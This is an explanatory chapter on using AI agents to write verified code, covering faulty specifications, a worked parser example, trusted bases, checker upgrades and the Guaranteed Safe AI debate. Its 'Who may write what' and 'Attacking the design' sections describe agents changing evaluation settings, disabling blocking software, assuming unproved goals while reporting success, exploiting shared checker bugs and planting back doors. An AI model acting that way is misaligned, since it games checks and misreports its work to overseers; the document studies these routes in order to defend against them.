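If two people or models write specifications from the same description, a proof assistant can check a proof that the specifications are equivalent. CLEVER accepts an AI-written specification only with a proof that it is equivalent to a human-written one.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tested newer AI agents on CLEVER. Under the benchmark's original rules, the agents completed as many as 59 of the 161 problems, up from one. Claude wrote specifications that seemed valid for 159 problems, but it could prove only 67 equivalent to the human-written ones, mainly because 80 of the human-written specifications were faulty. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted all of these findings. Another 13 problem descriptions had more than one reasonable interpretation.

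Disagreement between two specifications is useful because it can reveal a mistake or an ambiguity. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct, because two specifications written by the same model may contain the same mistake, and any two that no program can satisfy are equivalent.

Klaus describes a similar problem with programs. Her team used language models to rewrite part of a Linux video driver in Rust and compared the result with the original C code. The two versions agreed in all 54,019 test runs, but both had the same error in how they calculated the size of a video frame. Both multiply the bits per pixel by the width and height. With 32 bits per pixel and a frame of 16,384 by 8,192, the product is 2^32, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as 0. The Rust version was supposed to behave like the C version, so it reproduced the error.

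### Human review

Only a person can say whether a specification matches what they wanted. But people make mistakes, as the faulty specifications in CLEVER and the contradictory pair in *Vero* show. It helps to look for an absurd program that would satisfy the specification, such as a sorting program that always returns an empty list. The reader should also check every definition that the specification uses.

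The review is especially important when one model writes everything. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Claude wrote the theorem statements, main definitions and proofs for a cryptographic protocol, under human supervision. Its instructions were never to change a statement or definition unless explicitly asked. A model can ignore such an instruction, but a tool like comparator can detect the change. Neither the instruction nor the tool helps if the original statement was wrong, so someone needs to review it before the model starts the proof.

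## A trusted base for AI that writes and checks code

Suppose that a water company receives data files from its meters, and asks a team of AI agents to write a parser for them and prove it correct. A parser turns the bytes of a file into data that other programs can use. In this company's format, a file is a sequence of records. Each record starts with one byte giving its length, followed by that many bytes of data:

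```
File       2 65 66 1 67
Records    [65, 66] and [67]
```

A file that contains only `3 65 66` is invalid, because three bytes should follow the 3 and there are only two.

The company can specify the parser by defining the opposite function, which turns records into a file:

```
encode []          = []
encode (r :: rs)   = [length of r] ++ r ++ encode rs

For every file b:
  if b = encode rs for some list of records rs,  parse b = OK rs
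  otherwise                                      parse b = Error
```

A parser that always reports an error doesn't meet this specification, because some files are valid. But the company forgot to limit records to 255 bytes. A byte can't hold a number above 255, and eight-bit arithmetic turns 256 into 0, so a record of 256 bytes has the same length byte as an empty one. A file of 257 zeros could therefore be 257 empty records or a single record of 256 zeros. The parser would have to return both, so no program meets the specification.

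### Who may write what

The agents would soon discover the mistake, because their proof would fail. An agent that could edit the specification might add the missing limit. It might also delete the requirement to accept valid files, which would make the proof trivial. This division of work prevents that:

| Component | Who may write it | Who or what checks it | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The company, perhaps from an AI draft | People, and agents looking for counterexamples | A correct proof establishes the wrong thing |
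| Code | The agents | The proof | The proof fails, and the agents try again |
| Proof | The agents | Two or more proof checkers | The checkers reject it |
| Proof checker's kernel | Outside developers | Other kernels, or a proof about the kernel | A false proof may pass |
| Compiler | Anyone, if the proof covers the machine code | The same proof | The proof fails |
| Runtime | Outside developers | Tests, or a proof about the runtime | The parser may crash or corrupt memory |
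| Build system | Company staff | Deliberately false lemmas, and a second build elsewhere | An unchecked proof may count as checked |
| Deployment | Company staff | A comparison with the file that passed the checks | The meters' data goes to a different program |

Mistakes by the agents only cause delay, because a check outside their control rejects the faulty result. The agents are an oracle, like CompCert's register allocator, so they don't need to be trusted. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), which describes agents that prove that real-time tasks meet their deadlines, adds that the tools such agents use to search for a proof don't need to be trusted either.

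The agents must not be able to modify the specification or the checkers. This is a practical concern because OpenAI reported that some of its agents changed evaluation settings in July 2026 (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026).

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes the most complete attempt at such a division so far. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs for a set of programs that check the answers of automated solvers. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, and software then blocked the agents' attempts to change them. An agent that found a specification unworkable could report the conflict with evidence, but could not edit the specification. For the meter parser, the file of 257 zeros would be such evidence.

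The blocking software ran under the same user account as the agents, and Philipp acknowledges that an agent could deliberately disable it. The company should therefore keep the specification and the checkers on a separate computer and allow the agents only to submit files to it.

### The compiler and the solvers

The agents could write the parser in C, prove the C code correct, and trust a compiler. They could also prove a theorem about the machine code directly, which takes the compiler out of the trusted base. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, did this for xv6, a small operating system kernel for RISC-V processors, with proofs written mostly by Claude Code. Their theorem is about the bytes that the build produces, so a compiler bug would make the proof fail. In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, agents write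 the RISC-V assembly code themselves, with Lean proofs. Assembly code doesn't have the kind of undefined behaviour that complicates proofs about C.

Either way, the company has to trust a model of the processor. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official RISC-V model and found an error in it.

Agents may also use a solver, for example to show that no file makes the parser read past the end of its input. If the solver finds such a file, anyone can test it. If it reports that none exists, there is nothing to look at. The solver can supply a certificate instead, which a small program checks. Philipp gives an example with four conditions on x and y:

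```
1.  x or y
2.  x or not y
3.  not x or y
4.  not x or not y
5.  x                  from 1 and 2
6.  contradiction      from 5, 3 and 4
```

If x were false, line 1 would make y true and line 2 would fail, so x must be true. Then line 3 makes y true, and line 4 fails. The certificate lists the lines that each step uses, so the checker doesn't have to search. The comparison of seL4 with gcc's output relied on Z3 and SONOLAR without such a check. That was a gap, because Philipp's project found that four solvers, including Z3, could wrongly report that no solution exists. A fifth solver produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one it was given. The project also found soundness bugs in three certificate checkers.

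### A list of assumptions that ships with the parser

As early as 2014, Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014), in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, recommended that every claim of verification should state exactly what somebody had proved and under which assumptions. For the parser, the list could look like this:

```
Proved       For every file, the machine code returns what the
             specification requires, if it has enough memory
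Axioms       The three standard axioms of Lean
Checked by   Three kernels, with their version numbers
Trusted      The RISC-V model
             40 lines of C that read the file
             The operating system
Not proved   Running time
```

If an agent writes such a list by hand, the list may leave something out, as the libcrux status file did. In Philipp's project, a program compares the list with the axioms and bypasses in the code and fails if they differ. Nobody outside the agents' environment signs the lists yet, and nothing ties a list to a particular executable file, so a customer can't be sure that a list belongs to the program it came with.

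### Attacking the design

An agent that is stuck on the parser's proof could assume what it has to prove. Philipp cites an industrial report of a coding agent that used an assumption to suppress failing parts of a proof and still reported success. A tool like comparator would catch this, as well as a changed definition of `encode`. The company should still build the proof on one machine and check the exported result on another, and include a false lemma in each run to detect skipped proofs.

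Two other tricks could still work. An agent might exploit a bug that all the checkers share. Lean's official kernel and nanoda shared one in August 2026. Or the agent might write a parser that tries every possible list of records until one encodes to the file. This parser meets the specification, but could run for longer than the age of the universe on a 20-byte file. The remedy is to add a limit on running time to the specification, or at least to measure the running time.

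Philipp tested a similar design by planting defects in it. The verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforce the process let defects through in six places, which the project then fixed. Earlier, the code that decides whether a certificate is valid was verified, but the code that reported the decision was not, so a version with two exit commands swapped passed verification and printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate. The proof now also covers the choice of message.

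### When the agents improve their own checker

Suppose that checking the parser's proof takes an hour, and the agents offer a new checker that takes a minute. As with Milawa's levels, the company could admit the new checker only after the old one has accepted a proof that the new one is faithful. This rule works very well when authors are honest, but it is dangerous when they search for bugs. An agent that finds a bug in the old checker can use it once to "prove" that a checker that accepts everything is faithful. If developers fix the bug a week later, the bad checker will still be in place and will still accept everything.

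The company therefore has to keep the faithfulness proof, run it through several differently designed checkers, and run it again after every soundness fix. If the proof ever fails, the company has to withdraw the new checker and recheck everything it accepted. People outside the team should also review the claim itself, since a wrong definition of "accept" would make the proof worthless. The proof is about the new checker's definition, so the reviewers also need evidence that the executable matches it.

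Some upgrades can't meet the condition. A checker with an additional axiom will usually accept statements that the old one never could. Because of the Löbian obstacle, the old checker can't in general prove such a successor sound either. People have to decide whether to believe the axiom, and if they do, it belongs on the list of assumptions.

A compiler that the agents have improved could carry a back door like Thompson's. If agents maintain the proof checker, the compiler that builds it and the computer that runs both, no test inside that system can rule out a corruption that all three share. The company needs something outside the system that the agents have never been able to change.

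An anchor can be slow and old. For diverse double-compiling, it can be a compiler binary archived before the agents had access to anything, as long as it can compile the current source code correctly. That binary can't contain a back door that the agents planted. A second organisation can also rebuild the checker on its own computers and compare the bytes. For proofs, the anchor can be the original small checker, run on a computer that only staff can change and given enough time to recheck the most important theorems. But some proofs that a fast checker accepts are too large for a simple one, as Davis and Myreen found at Milawa's level 1.

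Philipp's project shows how an anchor can break a circular dependency. Its fast checkers are Rust programs that agents verified with Verus, which relies on Z3. The project used these same checkers to check Z3's answers in those proofs, so a broken checker might have approved a wrong answer about itself. However, except for one class of queries, an answer counted only if a second checker also accepted it. Agents had proved the second checker correct in Isabelle, whose kernel doesn't depend on Z3.

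### What verification costs now

Potts and colleagues put the cost of seL4's proofs at $362 per line of code for correctness and $78 for security. At those rates, the proofs for a 1,000-line parser would have cost $440,000. They expected later projects to cost about half as much. They also cite a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for systems certified to a high level by traditional methods, but that figure includes designing and writing the software. Some of them worked for General Dynamics, which supplied a related kernel and had an interest in a favourable comparison.

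AI has greatly reduced the human effort needed to verify code. According to Lean's slides, Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify part of the compiler for Move, a language for financial contracts, in 27 working days. The estimate without AI was five to six months.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed 102 days to verify xv6, including developing their method. Even if both worked on nothing else, that is about seven person-months for 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. seL4's first proof took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines. The xv6 proof covers several processor cores, boot code and assembly code, which seL4's first proof did not, but it doesn't show that programs can't learn each other's secrets. The xv6 proof also came 17 years later, with better tools and models to build on. These differences probably don't account for a gap of this size.

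The AI-written proof has about 240 lines for each line of xv6, while seL4's proof has 24 for each line of code. The AI-written proof is much longer partly because it deals with individual machine instructions. Nobody has to read it, but computers have to store and recheck it.

Proofs have also become practical for software that was not designed to be verified. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted the libraries' existing fuzz tests into specifications, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program fail. The proofs total about 180 million lines, and the work revealed hundreds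 of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

For the meter company, such a proof would rule out many attacks and require writing almost no specification. It would not show that the parser returns the right records, because a parser could avoid crashing by rejecting every file.

People now spend their time on other work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the intermediate specifications with the agents and wrote instructions about three times as long as their paper. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, see the bottleneck in specification and modelling. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that verification now makes fast AI development possible instead of slowing it down, but it draws on the experience of one formal methods specialist, who doesn't claim that it generalises. None of these sources gives a total cost that includes computing, so their cost per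 line can't yet be compared with seL4's.

### From files to the physical world

In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a similar division of work for powerful AI systems in general. Omohundro summarises the idea in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The AI system may compute anything, but must submit each solution with a proof that it meets a specification that includes safety conditions. A gatekeeper checks the proof and lets the solution affect the world only if the proof is correct.

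*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such approaches with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier. The world model for the meter parser is little more than a model of the processor, but for an AI system that runs a power grid, it has to include power stations, weather and customers.

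Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing tool, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this still requires someone to show that the world model matches the world. He cites Tegmark and Omohundro's suggestion that DNA synthesis machines should make only sequences that are provably safe for people. He thinks that would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

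Omohundro replies that they never meant a machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show that the machine can't make any others. This answers the objection by replacing the biological question with one about software and hardware. But the board can still be wrong, and researchers couldn't make a new sequence until the board had approved it.

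Ammann defends a more ambitious version. A model can be accurate without being exact, for example by predicting only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. She suggests showing that a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus in, the virus's genetic sequence is safe in that respect. The method would also reject some useful gene therapies. It depends on predicting every such interaction reliably, which she accepts isn't yet possible, and it doesn't cover sequences that do harm without infecting anyone.

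Another objection is that nobody can reason mathematically about billions of model weights. The gatekeeper doesn't need to, because it checks the proposed actions, not the network. A proposed action might still carry a hidden message. Ammann would require a proof that the solution is the only correct one, so that the AI system can only choose whether to answer. That works for some questions but not for code, because countless programs can meet the same specification, as they do for the meter specification, even though it fixes the parser's output for every file.

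She also proposes monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup if events depart from the model. The proof for the AI controller then only has to show that the backup could still recover over the next few steps, which is easier than proving long-term safety. An engineer could reasonably want both monitoring and a guarantee, because the guarantee is about the model and monitoring tests whether the model still matches events. Hatfield-Dodds, however, thinks monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

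The main disagreement is about scope. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but to all advanced AI to argue that it is necessary. Ammann concedes much of this. She considers power grids and supply chains suitable, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* makes the general point that proofs connect an implementation to its specification, but not the specification to the world. The evidence from CompCert and seL4 supports the critics, since even models of processors have contained errors, and processors are far simpler than cells or societies.

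The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the largest public attempt to develop these ideas, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme would no longer train specialised AI systems, because general models were improving so quickly. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, that the £18 million for that work went to tools for modelling and proof instead, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

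Ammann now directs the programme, which runs until the end of 2027 and focuses first on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a funding call with two tracks, one for teams that build and verify critical components and one for teams that attack them. This work is much closer to the meter parser than to a guarantee about AI in general, and it is in the area where the evidence that proofs work is strongest.

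### The assumptions that remain

Ammann's thesis predicts that as proofs scale up, trust will concentrate in specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit with particular care. The table lists the assumptions for the parser, and its last row covers systems that act in the physical world.

| Assumption | Evidence so far | Oversight it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The specification describes what the company wanted | Human reviewers missed errors in both CLEVER and *Vero* | People read every definition, try it on real files and approve each change |
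| The logic is consistent | Decades of study have found no contradiction in the established logics | People approve any new axiom |
| At least one checker rejects each false proof | AI found several bugs in Lean's kernel in 2026, and nanoda shared one | Differently designed checkers, prompt updates and rechecking of old proofs |
| A replacement checker is faithful | Milawa's proofs show that the method works, but its authors were honest | Outside review, an anchor the agents can't change, and rechecking after every fix |
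| The processor behaves like its model | Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the official RISC-V model | Tests on real chips, especially of the instructions the parser uses |
| The code that reads the file and the operating system work | Fonseca and colleagues found 11 of their 16 bugs in such connecting code | Fuzzing, and as little of this code as possible |
| The build ran every check | IronFleet's build accepted a false claim, and libcrux's skipped proofs | A false lemma in every run, and a second build elsewhere |
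| The agents can't alter the specification, the checkers or the results | Tools that enforce the process in Philipp's project failed in six places | Separate computers, and regular attacks by an outside team |
| The company installs the program that passed | Philipp's lists of assumptions have no outside signature yet | An outside party signs the file, and staff compare it before installing |
| The parser is fast enough | One correct but useless parser would try every list of records | A proved limit, or measurements on large and hostile files |
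| A world model allows for everything that matters | Models are good for some engineered systems and poor for biology and human behaviour | Review by experts in the field, monitoring and a tested backup |
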